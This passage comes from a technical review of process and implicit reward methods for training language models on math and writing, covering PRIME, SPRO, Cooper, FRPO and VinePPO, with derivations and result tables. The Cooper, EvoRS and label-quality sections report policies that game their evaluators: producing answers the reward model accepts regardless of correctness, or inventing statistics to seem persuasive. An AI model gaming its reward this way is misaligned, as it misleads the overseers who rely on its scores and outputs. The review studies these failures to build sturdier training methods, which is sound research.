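Yuan and colleagues trained evaluators on 33,000 math problems with eight responses each, then used them to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three generators. Average accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 48.4 percent with the training method above and 50.4 percent with a variant that learns from pairs of right and wrong responses. A PRM trained on repeated completions for the same problems reached 47.8 percent and took 38.8 times as much computation to build as the 48.4 percent evaluator. Since the accuracies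 are close, the main advantage of the method above is that it needs less computation. The test measures only how well the evaluators choose between whole responses.

### What the running total measures

Suppose we stop partway through a response and add up the token rewards so far. Yuan and colleagues prove that

running total = β × log(average of e^(reward ÷ β))

where the average covers all the ways the reference model might complete the prefix, and "reward" is the evaluator's reward for the completed response. This quantity is called a *soft value*. It lies between the average reward of the completions and the highest one. A large β brings it close to the average, and a small β brings it close to the highest.

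The proof takes only a few lines. For a complete response, e^(reward ÷ β) is simply the evaluator's probability divided by the reference model's. Both probabilities can be split into one for the prefix and one for the completion:

e^(reward ÷ β) = ratio for the prefix × ratio for the completion

The first ratio is the same for every completion. To average the second ratio over the reference model's completions, we weight each completion by the reference model's probability for it. This weight cancels the ratio's denominator and leaves the evaluator's probability. The evaluator's probabilities sum to 1 over all possible completions, so the second ratio averages to 1. The average of e^(reward ÷ β) is therefore the first ratio, which is the ratio for the prefix, and β times its logarithm is the running total.

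As a numerical check, suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives each of two completions a probability of 0.5. The evaluator gives the prefix 1.2 times the probability that the reference model does, and gives the completions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios for the complete responses are 1.2 × (0.8 / 0.5) = 1.92 and 1.2 × (0.2 / 0.5) = 0.48. Their average is 1.2, which matches the proof.

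The result doesn't yet connect the running total to the chance of a right answer, because it concerns the rewards that the evaluator assigns, whether or not they are accurate. The connection is clearest in an ideal case. Suppose the evaluator ends up as the reference model restricted to its correct responses: it gives wrong responses no probability and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. By Bayes' rule, the ratio for a prefix is then the reference model's chance of success from that prefix divided by its chance from the bare problem, which gives

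reward of a step = β × log(chance of success after the step ÷ chance before it)

In the pencil problem, the chances were 60 percent at the start and 70, 5 and 2 percent after the three lines. The rewards are +0.15β, −2.64β and −0.92β, so the faulty line gets by far the largest penalty. These rewards are a logarithmic version of the progress measure that Setlur and colleagues prefer.

This ideal evaluator would answer correctly every time if it were used to write solutions, and real evaluators fall far short of that. When Yuan and colleagues used the evaluator trained on single responses to write solutions to the MATH problems, it solved 28.6 percent, while the model it started from solved 45.2 percent. It could still rank finished responses usefully, but there is little reason to assume that its token rewards closely follow the chance of success.

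Even the ideal evaluator would measure the reference model's chance of success, not the policy's, because that is the chance the formula contains. An outdated completer causes the same mismatch. Training the evaluator on newer responses doesn't remove it; the trainer would have to replace the reference model with the current policy.

### PRIME step by step

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, update an implicit PRM throughout reinforcement learning. Their method, PRIME, begins with three copies of the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, which serve as the policy, the evaluator and the reference model. It then repeats the following steps:

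1. Draw 256 problems and have the policy write four responses to each.
2. Check the responses with an exact verifier. A math answer earns 1 or 0, and a program earns the share of tests it passes.
3. Keep only problems of medium difficulty, judged by how often the policy solved them.
4. Run the evaluator and the reference model on the remaining responses and compute the token rewards.
5. Train the evaluator on the outcome labels from step 2.
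6. Combine the outcome rewards and token rewards into advantages.
7. Update the policy.

Training the evaluator requires no labels or responses beyond those already used to train the policy. Because step 4 comes before step 5, the evaluator scores each batch before learning from it. Cui and colleagues also tried scoring the batch again after the update. The second scores were more accurate, but the policy's training rewards hardly changed.

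The advantage in step 6 has two parts. The first is the response's outcome reward minus the average outcome reward of the other three responses. If the outcomes are 1, 0, 0, 1, this part is +0.67 for a right answer and −0.67 for a wrong one. The second part subtracts the average token reward in the other responses from each token's reward, then sums the results from the current token to the end of the response.

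If each line of the faulty pencil solution is treated as a single token, and the lines have rewards of +0.1, −0.6 and −0.1 after the subtraction, the sums from each line onward are −0.6, −0.7 and −0.1. Adding the outcome part gives advantages of −1.27, −1.37 and −0.77. The faulty second line gets the largest penalty, but the correct first line is penalized nearly as much because its sum includes the penalty for the mistake that follows. The process-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* has the same weakness.

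PRIME nevertheless improved results with four reinforcement learning algorithms. The table gives average accuracy on seven math and programming benchmarks after 240 training steps. The starting model scored 28.8 percent.

| Algorithm | Outcome reward alone (%) | With PRIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, the default described above | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

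Cui and colleagues report 36.9 percent for RLOO with the outcome reward alone, but the seven scores they list average 38.1, so the gain over this baseline is 2.9 points, not 4.1. The scores are also noisy. AIME 2024, one of the benchmarks, has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves its score by 3.3 points. The improvement across all four algorithms is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

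With RLOO, PRIME reached the same training reward in 40 percent as many training steps. But in timings by Wu and colleagues, a PRIME step took almost four times as long as a GRPO step. At that ratio, the PRIME run would take about 1.6 times as long despite using fewer steps.

### Fixed and updated evaluators

To test whether the updates matter, Cui and colleagues trained a second evaluator in advance on 500,000 responses from Llama and Qwen models. They used it in one run without updates and one with them, and compared both runs with one using PRIME's usual evaluator, which begins as an untrained copy of the starting policy.

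At first, the fixed evaluator was the best at telling the policy's right responses from its wrong ones, but its accuracy fell during training while the accuracy of both updated evaluators rose. The policy also did better when the pre-trained evaluator was updated than when it stayed fixed. The best policy was trained with the updated evaluator that had no advance training. Cui and colleagues suspect that this evaluator benefited from learning only from the policy's own responses.

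This is good evidence that updating an evaluator keeps it accurate about whole responses. The accuracy measure compares the total reward of a correct response with that of an incorrect one, so it doesn't test whether the evaluator rewards the right steps.

### One label for a thousand token rewards

In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, a PRIME response to a math problem has about 1,300 tokens. The evaluator produces a reward for each token but is trained on a single outcome label for the whole response. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that this training constrains only the sum of the rewards. Suppose the three lines of the pencil solution have rewards of +0.1, −0.6 and −0.1, which total −0.6. Rewards of −0.6, +0.1 and −0.1 would fit the label just as well, but they would penalize the correct line. The evaluator could also put most of the penalty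 on a formatting habit that happens to be common in wrong responses.

This is consistent with the proof that the running total is a soft value, because the soft value depends on the evaluator's rewards for *every* possible completion, and the vast majority of those never appear in training. An evaluator that was right about all completions would also be right about the prefixes, but one trained on a handful of responses per problem can fit the labels and still be badly wrong partway through a response.

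The remedy is to train on the prefixes directly. After each token, Gao, Chen and colleagues divide the running total by the number of tokens so far and train this score to predict the final outcome. Each prefix is labeled a success or failure according to how the full response turned out. FreePRM labels steps the same way. Many of the labels for a single response are misleading, but if 70 of 100 responses that pass through "5 × 12 = 60" reach the right answer, 70 of the 100 labels for that prefix are positive, so the evaluator can learn how often the prefix leads to a right answer.

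The reward for a token is still the change in the running total, and only the training differs. The scores aren't exact probabilities, because the training also pushes successes and failures apart by a fixed margin.

The next table compares the two ways of training the evaluator. ProcessBench measures how well the evaluator locates the first error. The last three columns give the policy's average accuracy on five math benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

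| Model | F1, trained on the sum | F1, trained on prefixes | Outcome reward alone (%) | PRIME (%) | GRPO with prefix-trained evaluator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

Prefix training improved error detection for all four models, especially the small ones. It helped much less with choosing among complete responses. For Qwen3-8B, the average accuracy of the chosen responses was 46.7 percent with the old training and 46.8 percent with prefix training. Format may explain part of the difference between the two tests, since the ProcessBench solutions don't look like the structured responses the evaluators were trained on.

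The policy results are weaker. In this comparison, PRIME did better than the outcome reward on the Qwen models and worse on the Llama models, so the gains Cui and colleagues found may depend on the model. The prefix-trained evaluator helped in all four cases, but by only 0.1 points on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.5 on Llama-3.2-1B.

Gao, Chen and colleagues also tested how well a single token's reward predicts the final result. They stopped responses at random points, tried the five most probable next tokens, and let the policy finish once from each. Across 2,500 such branches, the correlation between the token's reward and the final result was 0.02. That isn't surprising, since one token rarely decides a solution and a single attempt is a noisy measure. The running total of the rewards did better, with an AUC of 0.64. An AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random success above a random failure,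 so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They conclude that the token reward is a local hint to the policy, not an estimate of long-term success.

The outcome reward therefore remains the main signal, and the token rewards supplement it. An extension called DistRL also applies the token rewards to words the policy didn't write but gave a probability of at least 10 percent. This requires no extra responses and raised the averages for the Qwen models to 16.7 and 37.7 percent.

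### When updating makes the evaluator worse

Updating an evaluator can produce a worse policy than keeping it frozen. Gao, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with a frozen prefix-trained evaluator and with one that they updated on each new batch. With plain updates, the evaluator's accuracy soon fell almost to chance, and the policy ended training with a lower score than the one trained with the frozen evaluator.

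The cause was an imbalance in the labels. If the policy solves an easy problem nearly every time, the evaluator can reduce its training error by approving everything the policy writes for it. Two changes corrected this. The first adjusted the threshold for each problem to its success rate, so the evaluator has to learn what makes a response better or worse than usual. The second gave rare outcomes more weight. If three of four responses are right, each right response gets a weight of 0.25 and the wrong one gets 0.75, so the two groups count equally.

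Training was stable with either correction and worked best with both. On Qwen3-0.6B, using both raised the policy's average from 15.4 to 16.7 percent. This 1.3-point gain is nearly twice PRIME's 0.7-point gain over the outcome reward for the same model in the table above.

The choice of reference model also mattered here. Using the current policy as the reference instead of the original model raised the average from 15.2 to 16.7 percent on Qwen3-0.6B and from 3.8 to 4.8 percent on Llama-3.2-1B. We would expect this if the original model's chances of success had become a poor guide to the policy's. Gao, Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, that updates become noisier as the policy moves away from a fixed reference. Cui and colleagues made the same change in PRIME and saw no clear difference in training rewards, so the benefit may depend on the rest of the method.

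### Cooper: an updated judge of whole answers

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) compare fixed and updated evaluators in *Cooper*. Their reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and scores a complete response, given the problem and the reference answer. They trained two small policies on 10,000 math problems and measured average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Source of rewards | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-1B (%) |
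|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based answer checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Reward model, fixed | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Reward model, updated | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(The paper prints 38.9 percent for the fixed reward model with Qwen, but the five scores average 29.2.)

With the fixed reward model, accuracy on MATH problems dropped from 58 to below 52 percent around training step 120, just as the training reward jumped to nearly 1. The policy had learned to produce responses that the reward model accepted whether or not they were correct. With updates to the reward model, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

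For each update, Hong and colleagues take a response that the rule-based checker accepts and ask an assistant model to rewrite it so that it reaches a wrong answer. They then train the reward model to score the original above the rewritten version. They don't use the checker's rejections of the policy's responses as labels, because many are mistaken. In a test on 1,098 responses, 96 percent of those the checker accepted were right, but it rejected 37 percent of the right ones, usually because it couldn't extract an answer from an unusual format.

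The updated reward model's accuracy on a standard test set stayed near 89.7 percent throughout training, and the fixed one had scored 89.4 percent before training began. This 0.3-point difference is too small to predict that one would lead to a collapse and the other wouldn't, so accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to whether an evaluator can withstand training.

It is less clear why the updates worked so well. The wrong examples are rewritten versions of correct responses, so the reward model may never be trained on the deceptive responses labelled as wrong. Perhaps frequent updates prevent the policy from exploiting any one weakness for long. The updated model beat the simple rule-based checker by only half a point, so for problems like these a trainer could get almost the same result without a reward model.

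### Rewriting the criteria during training

In open-ended writing, which has no answer key, an evaluator can also become outdated when the policy improves until all its responses satisfy the same general criteria. The scores then no longer distinguish the responses.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes an evaluator made of two models. The first takes a set of current responses and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria for them, and the second, which is frozen, applies the criteria to each response. Training alternates between updating the first model and updating the policy.

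Part of the criteria writer's reward depends on how well each criterion divides the responses:

separation = share that pass × share that fail

With four responses, a criterion earns a reward of 0.25 if two of them pass it and nothing if all four do. But "contains an error" and "contains no error" split the responses equally well, so this reward can't identify which responses are better. A criterion based on length or layout could also split them evenly. The developers therefore add a second reward for agreeing with a fixed collection of ranked responses. Their evaluator, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, trained better policies than a 70-billion-parameter reward model did. WeChat's search service now uses a model trained this way. The criteria change with the policy, but the evaluator still relies on the ranked collection to learn which responses are better.

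*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows changes to the scoring method as well as the criteria. If a policy starts inventing statistics to make its writing more persuasive, adding "claims are supported" to a list of ten criteria may barely lower the total score, whereas a separate penalty could outweigh what the policy gains by inventing them. Every five training steps, a language model reviews recent responses and their scores, looks for a failure of this kind, and proposes several changes. The system tests each proposal on the same responses and adopts one only if it corrects the failure without disturbing scores that were already sensible.

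Policies trained this way gained 2.1 points on a writing benchmark and 4.8 on a role-play benchmark. Language models judged both benchmarks, so the gains could partly reflect preferences that the judges share with the evaluator. Testing changes on saved responses is still a sensible precaution, because plain updates easily ruined the evaluator in the Llama experiment. EvoRS, like Cooper and DynamicRubric, scores whole responses, so results from these methods don't show whether rewritten criteria would keep *step* scores accurate.

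### When fresh labels are wrong or missing

The quality of its new labels limits how good an updated evaluator can be. PRIME and prefix training both base their labels on final answers, so a response that reaches the correct answer through two errors that cancel out counts as a success. If the policy gets better at reaching correct answers through bad reasoning, the evaluator learns from the new labels to approve that reasoning, and more frequent updates would make this happen faster.

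Systematic errors in an answer checker would pass into the evaluator. In the Cooper test, the rule-based checker misjudged 219 of the 1,098 responses, 204 of them correct answers that it rejected. An evaluator trained on all its verdicts could learn to penalise unusual formatting and spread that penalty over the steps as if the reasoning were wrong.

On very hard problems, the labels are accurate but carry almost no information. If all four responses are wrong, PRIME discards the problem, so the evaluator is not updated and the policy gets no reward that could distinguish a promising attempt from a hopeless one. Setlur and colleagues expect step rewards from a different prover to help most on these problems. An evaluator that learns only from the current policy's successes cannot learn from such a problem until the policy solves it at least once.

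## Can the policy's own probabilities serve as step rewards?

PRIME trains a second model and turns its token probabilities into rewards. SPRO (Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization) puts the policy in that model's place:

reward of a token = β × log(policy's probability for the token ÷ reference model's probability for it)

Fei, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Masked Step Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* that this reward should work. (The SPRO timings by Wu and colleagues come from another version of this paper, whose first author is Wu Fei.) SPRO still uses an answer key for its outcome rewards.

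### Every language model is optimal for some reward

The argument starts from a result that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2024. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) restates it: a language model is an optimal soft Q-function "under some reward". A *Q-function* gives the total reward to expect after choosing a particular next token. The *soft* version also values randomness, so its best policy spreads probability over several tokens instead of always choosing the top one:

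probability of a token = e^((Q of the token − V) ÷ β)

V, the soft value of the prefix, is β times the logarithm of the sum of e^(Q ÷ β) over all possible tokens.

A language model computes probabilities in the same way. It gives every token a raw score, called a *logit*, then raises e to each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. If we define Q as β × the logit, the two formulas are identical. Suppose β is 1 and the policy has just written "60 − 18 =" in the pencil problem. It gives "48" a logit of 2 and "42" a logit of 0, and we ignore all other tokens. V is then log(e² + e⁰) = 2.13, and the formula gives the same probabilities as the model, 0.88 for "48" and 0.12 for "42".

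To get from Q to a reward, Fei and colleagues use an equation that includes the reference model:

Q of a token = its reward + β × log(reference model's probability) + V of the next prefix

Combining the two equations gives

reward of a token + V after it − V before it = β × log(policy's probability ÷ reference model's probability)

### From log-ratios to advantages

When we add this up over the tokens written so far, each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

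sum of the log-ratio rewards = token rewards so far + V of the current prefix − V of the bare problem

The first two terms on the right are the reward already earned and the reward still expected. The last term is the same for every response to the problem, so it cancels when SPRO compares those responses.

SPRO makes this comparison separately at each token position. It takes a response's cumulative value at, say, token 50 and subtracts the average at token 50 over all the responses in the group that are at least that long. Fei and colleagues call the result the *masked step advantage* and add it to GRPO's usual one:

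advantage of a token = outcome advantage + (cumulative value − group mean at the same position)

Suppose two responses have cumulative values of 0.3 and −0.1 at token 50. The mean is 0.1, so the masked step advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. If the first response is right and the second is wrong, the outcome advantages are +1 and −1, and the totals are +1.2 and −1.2. If the first is wrong and the second is right, the totals are −0.8 and +0.8. If the second response ended before token 50, the mean includes only the first response, whose masked step advantage is therefore 0.

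Comparing equal positions also removes a bias toward longer responses. The average log-ratio of a token sampled from the policy is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so cumulative values tend to grow with response length.

These values represent large changes in probability. If β is 0.05, as in PRIME, a value of 0.3 means the policy gives the text e⁶ ≈ 400 times the reference model's probability, and a value of −0.1 means about a seventh of the reference model's probability.

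### Which reward is it?

The proof works for any logits, including the ones above, where the policy gives "48" a higher probability than the correct "42". That policy is optimal for some reward, but that reward favours a subtraction error.

*LC-ERD* (2026), a later method that also reads a reward from the model's logits, gives a reason to expect something better. It relates ordinary pretraining to *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and concludes that the logits contain a reward for the logical consistency of the training text. But the relation itself supports only a reward for resembling that text, which includes plenty of incorrect arithmetic.

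*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that behaviour also doesn't determine a unique reward. Logits of 102 and 100 would give the same probabilities as 2 and 0, but V would be 102.13 instead of 2.13. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a model's implied values can therefore be arbitrarily inaccurate. SPRO avoids this problem by using only probabilities. It can't tell whether a token earns a reward itself or leads to a better position, but that matters less because two rewards have the same optimal policy if they differ only by the change in some function of the prefix. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) cites a 1999 lemma by Ng and colleagues for this result.

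The more serious difficulty is that the current policy is already optimal for the implied reward. If a trainer maximised that reward with the KL penalty the derivation assumes, the policy wouldn't change, and it would still write "48" 88 percent of the time.

Fei and colleagues reply that training brings the policy closer to the best policy for the task, so its implied reward should get closer to the task's reward. They add that a policy near the optimum must give more accurate rewards than a separately trained PRM, because otherwise the PRM would be the better policy. This assumes that a model that is better at solving problems is also better at scoring responses. The evaluator that Yuan and colleagues trained on outcome labels is a counterexample, because it was useful for ranking responses even though it solved far fewer problems than the model it started from.

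The log-ratio between a policy and its reference model can be uninformative even when the policy is strong. If the two models are identical, every log-ratio is 0, no matter how good they are at mathematics.

### Rewarding changes that training has already made

In SPRO, the policy and the reference model start as copies of the same model, so the process rewards are zero at first, as Fei and colleagues acknowledge. The log-ratios between the two models' probabilities become nonzero only after outcome rewards have changed the policy, so they mostly reflect earlier updates.

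When a response with a bad line still reaches the right answer, GRPO reinforces the bad line too. The line then has a positive log-ratio, and SPRO gives it extra credit the next time it appears. The same happens to good lines, which should appear in successful responses more often than bad ones. The extra credit could well speed up learning on average as a result, but it contains no new evidence about which lines are good.

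PRIME has more protection against this. It fits its evaluator to the outcome labels of each new batch, so if the evaluator overrates a wrong response, the fit directly lowers that response's reward. In SPRO, the outcome advantage has to lower the response's probability while the log-ratio may be raising it. With β at 0.05, a wrong response can even receive positive credit. Its masked step advantage exceeds 1 once its summed log-ratio is more than 20 above the group mean. Over 1,000 tokens, this takes an average difference of only 0.02 per token, or 2 percent in the probability ratio.

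Most of that cumulative value cancels over many responses, however. When the policy chooses its next token, the log-ratios of the earlier tokens are already fixed and don't favour any choice over another. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, use the same fact to drop past terms from their own method. What remains on average is the log-ratio of the current token. (The cancellation isn't exact in SPRO, because the trainer also divides by response length and selects problems by how often the policy solves them.)

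The remaining term amplifies the difference between the policy and the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives each of two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The log-ratios are then +0.18 and −0.22, so SPRO pushes the policy further toward the first token, whether or not that token is better.

An experiment by Cui and colleagues also suggests that the running total over earlier tokens helps little. When they subtracted PRIME's running total from the outcome reward as a baseline, the policy averaged 36.6 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 35.8 for ordinary PPO and 39.4 for PPO with PRIME's usual rewards. SPRO adds the running total instead of subtracting it, but the sign doesn't matter because the term cancels on average.

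### The usual KL penalty has the opposite sign

SPRO adds the quantity that a standard KL penalty subtracts. Both choices can start from the same mathematics, because the best policy under a KL penalty has a simple property that Yao and colleagues state:

reward of a response − β × log(best policy's probability ÷ reference model's probability) = the same constant for every response

Suppose β is 1 and the reference model writes a right response, with reward 1, and a wrong one, with reward 0, half the time each. The best policy writes them 73 and 27 percent of the time. The log-ratios are +0.38 and −0.62, and subtracting them from the rewards leaves 0.62 in both cases, so changing the policy further would bring no gain. At this point the log-ratio indicates which response is better, as SPRO's argument requires. Before the policy reaches this point, the penalty makes a departure from the reference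 model worthwhile only if it earns enough reward, whereas SPRO treats the departure itself as evidence that it was justified.

Adding the log-ratios would give totals of 1.38 and −0.62, and the gap would widen as the policy moved further. The widening is harmless here, because the policy should always write the correct response. But if both responses were correct and the policy had drifted by chance to writing one 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, a KL penalty would pull it back toward an even split, while SPRO's extra term would push it toward writing only one of them.

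The sum that Yao and colleagues use also runs in the other direction. They argue that an early token affects what the policy writes later, so it should bear part of the penalty for later departures. The usual GRPO penalty ignores this effect because it treats each token separately. Their method, FRPO, uses

advantage of a token = outcome advantage − β × sum of the log-ratios from this token to the end

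The table applies both methods to a response of three tokens. SPRO's values are before it subtracts the group mean.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β × log-ratio | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| SPRO adds | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| FRPO adds | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on about 12,000 math problems. They report how often at least one of 16 responses was right, and the table gives the average over six benchmarks.

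| Training | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| GRPO with the usual penalty | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| GRPO with the penalty inside the reward | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| FRPO | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

FRPO did much better than the alternatives on the largest model, but the usual penalty did better on the 4-billion-parameter one. This is fairly good evidence that log-ratios can provide useful step-level credit when the trainer subtracts them. It doesn't show whether SPRO's sign is worse, because Yao and colleagues didn't test SPRO.

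The collapsed runs subtracted the whole response's penalty from its reward before GRPO normalised the rewards. Yao and colleagues had predicted that this would cause trouble. Dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales the penalty along with the outcome reward and gives every token the same share of it. If all the responses in a group are correct, small differences in their penalties become advantages of around +1 and −1.

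Fei and colleagues also report a collapse, in an ablation that used the plain log-ratio as the process reward. SPRO's results therefore depend on how it processes the log-ratios, and the derivation alone doesn't make the log-ratios safe to use as rewards. The collapse may occur because a positive log-ratio reward has no upper limit, so the policy can keep increasing it by favouring text that the reference model would almost never write. But the runs by Yao and colleagues collapsed with the opposite sign, so the sign can't explain every such failure.

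It is also unclear which sign SPRO's code used. The published formula adds the log-ratios, but the setup notes mention enabling the "kl-in-reward" option, which normally subtracts them. Fei and colleagues may have adapted the option to fit their formula. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the sign first.

### What SPRO achieved

Fei and colleagues trained Eurus-2-7B-SFT, the fine-tuned model that Cui and colleagues used for PRIME, on the same math and programming problems. The table gives the highest accuracy during training, averaged over four math and two programming benchmarks.

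| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.3 |
| GRPO | 34.2 |
| PRIME | 36.0 |
| SPRO | 38.6 |

(The paper prints 22.8 for the starting model, but its six scores average 23.3.)

SPRO scores 4.4 percentage points higher than GRPO and 2.6 higher than PRIME, which are relative gains of 12.9 and 7.2 percent. Fei and colleagues claim gains of 17.5 and 8.3 percent, which are larger than those calculated from the table. Taking the highest test score during training also favours whichever run happens to fluctuate upward, although the results were similar at step 400, at 33.5 for GRPO, 36.0 for PRIME and 38.4 for SPRO.

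The gain was smaller with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 20.4 percent before training. After 224 training steps, it averaged 21.0 percent with GRPO, 20.9 with PRIME and 22.4 with SPRO, so none of the methods improved it much. SPRO's 1.4-point lead over GRPO is a relative gain of 6.7 percent.

Fei and colleagues also tried SPRO on ordinary conversations, with a separate reward model supplying the outcome rewards. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with SPRO and with GRPO, then had GPT-4o compare the two versions' replies to 300 prompts. GPT-4o judged SPRO's reply better 64 percent of the time and GRPO's 17 percent, with the rest tied. This is the largest difference in the paper, but it depends on one model's judgments.

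SPRO's math responses averaged 941 tokens over five benchmarks, about 29 percent fewer than GRPO's 1,334. Fei and colleagues credit the token-by-token feedback. Their one worked example suggests, more specifically, that SPRO's responses may be shorter because it dropped a routine the starting model had learned. Cui and colleagues had fine-tuned that model to begin by assessing the problem and then work through named actions such as "verify" and "synthesize". In the example, all three policies reach the right answer, but the GRPO and PRIME responses keep much of this routine, while SPRO's goes straight to the algebra. SPRO's reward would amplify this kind of departure from the reference model. Here the change saved tokens without reducing accuracy, but the same mechanism could remove a useful habit, such as checking the work.

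The policy's entropy rose from 0.13 to 0.35 during SPRO training, while PRIME's fell sharply in the first 100 steps. Fei and colleagues interpret the higher entropy as a sign of exploration and protection against reward hacking. It may well help exploration, but a varied policy can still exploit errors in its rewards. The higher entropy also doesn't confirm the theory behind SPRO, because FRPO kept entropy higher too while subtracting the log-ratios.

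### A lower score than PRIME's developers report

Fei and colleagues also tested SPRO on seven benchmarks with the same names as those in the PRIME paper. SPRO averaged 36.57 percent after 432 training steps, while Cui and colleagues report 41.0 percent for PRIME after 240 steps from the same starting model.

| | SPRO, by Fei and colleagues | PRIME, by Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's average (%) | 27.64 | 28.8 |
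| Average after training (%) | 36.57 | 41.0 |
| Gain (points) | 8.9 | 12.2 |
| Training steps | 432 | 240 |
| Learning rate | starts at 0.000001, then decays | constant 0.0000005 |
| Outcome advantage | GRPO | RLOO |

The starting model's scores differ by 1.2 points, so the two teams must have tested it differently, perhaps with other prompts, sampling settings or versions of the programming benchmark. That accounts for only part of the 4.4-point gap. The learning rate and the choice of RLOO could explain more. With GRPO, Cui and colleagues reached 37.8 percent using PRIME and 36.1 percent using outcome rewards alone. SPRO's 36.57 percent is only about half a point above the PRIME paper's result for GRPO with outcome rewards alone. One more correct answer on AIME 2024 would raise the seven-benchmark average by about as much.

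This raises the possibility that the PRIME and GRPO runs in the SPRO paper were weaker than they could have been, though it doesn't prove that PRIME is better, since comparisons across papers are unreliable. Fei and colleagues kept the main settings the same for all three methods, which is fair in one sense but may suit one method more than another.

In the SPRO paper, a PRIME training step takes almost four times as long as a GRPO step. Cui and colleagues measured 680 seconds per step for PRIME and 531 for RLOO, a difference of 28 percent. At those speeds, PRIME would reach RLOO's training reward in about half the time, since it needs 40 percent as many steps. SPRO's claim to match PRIME's accuracy with 15 percent of the GPU-hours therefore depends heavily on how PRIME was run.

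No one seems to have independently replicated SPRO. A good replication would tune GRPO, PRIME and SPRO separately and include a run with the sign of SPRO's extra term reversed. Another run could shuffle the cumulative values among the responses in each group. If that run did as well as normal SPRO, the gains couldn't come from identifying which steps are good.

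## Can the policy measure its steps by finishing them many times?

SPRO's log-ratios take little computation, but they don't measure whether a step helps. A trainer can measure this directly by stopping after the step, having the current policy finish the solution several times, and checking the answers. The step's reward is the change in success rate from before the step to after it.

In the earlier Math-Shepherd example, six of eight attempts succeeded after line 1 of the pencil solution, and one of eight succeeded after line 2. With the same counts, line 2 gets a reward of 0.125 − 0.75 = −0.625 here. The trainer uses the counts to update the policy that made the attempts, not to train a PRM, so there is no evaluator-policy mismatch as long as the attempts are fresh. The policy has no learned evaluator to exploit, but it can still exploit errors in the answer checker. The method works only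 where a checker exists, and it requires many more rollouts.

### How much noise eight attempts leave

If the true success rate is p and the policy makes K independent attempts, the measured rate has

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ K)

With eight attempts and a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.18. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that the error is largest at 0.5 and is zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails.

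A step's reward is the difference between two measured rates, so its standard error is about 0.25 when both true rates are near 0.5. A step would have to change the success rate by about 0.5, or two standard errors, to stand out. The table shows how the computation grows for a solution with nine steps. The last column is steps × K ÷ 2, as in the earlier labelling estimate.

| Attempts per step | Standard error of a step's reward | Change that stands out | Extra text, relative to the solution |
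|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 36× |
| 32 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 144× |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 900× |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many attempts. Cutting the solution into twice as many steps doubles the compute if the number of attempts per step stays the same, but each step then probably has a smaller effect and so needs more attempts.

Training can tolerate more noise than the table suggests, because errors in individual step rewards average out over many responses. The outcome reward is also noisier. At a success rate of 0.5, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, twice the error of a step reward based on eight attempts.

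Hard problems are a more serious obstacle. If the policy succeeds 1 percent of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92 percent of cases. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, analyses a solution in which every remaining choice must go right. For the reward of a correct choice to be as large as its standard error, the policy needs roughly

attempts = 1 ÷ ((1 − p)² × P)

where p is the chance of making this choice correctly and P is the chance of success afterwards. If every choice has a 70 percent chance of going right, this is 66 attempts with five choices left and about 390 with ten. A critic like PPO's avoids this cost because it predicts the value of a prefix in one pass, but its predictions can be systematically wrong.

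### VinePPO replaces the critic with nine attempts

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaced the critic's predictions in PPO with success rates from nine attempts and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. It split GSM8K solutions into steps at line breaks. For MATH, it split them at line breaks and punctuation outside formulas, then split any step longer than 100 characters at a point such as an equals sign where possible. All tokens in a step receive the same advantage. The policy doesn't train on the extra attempts.

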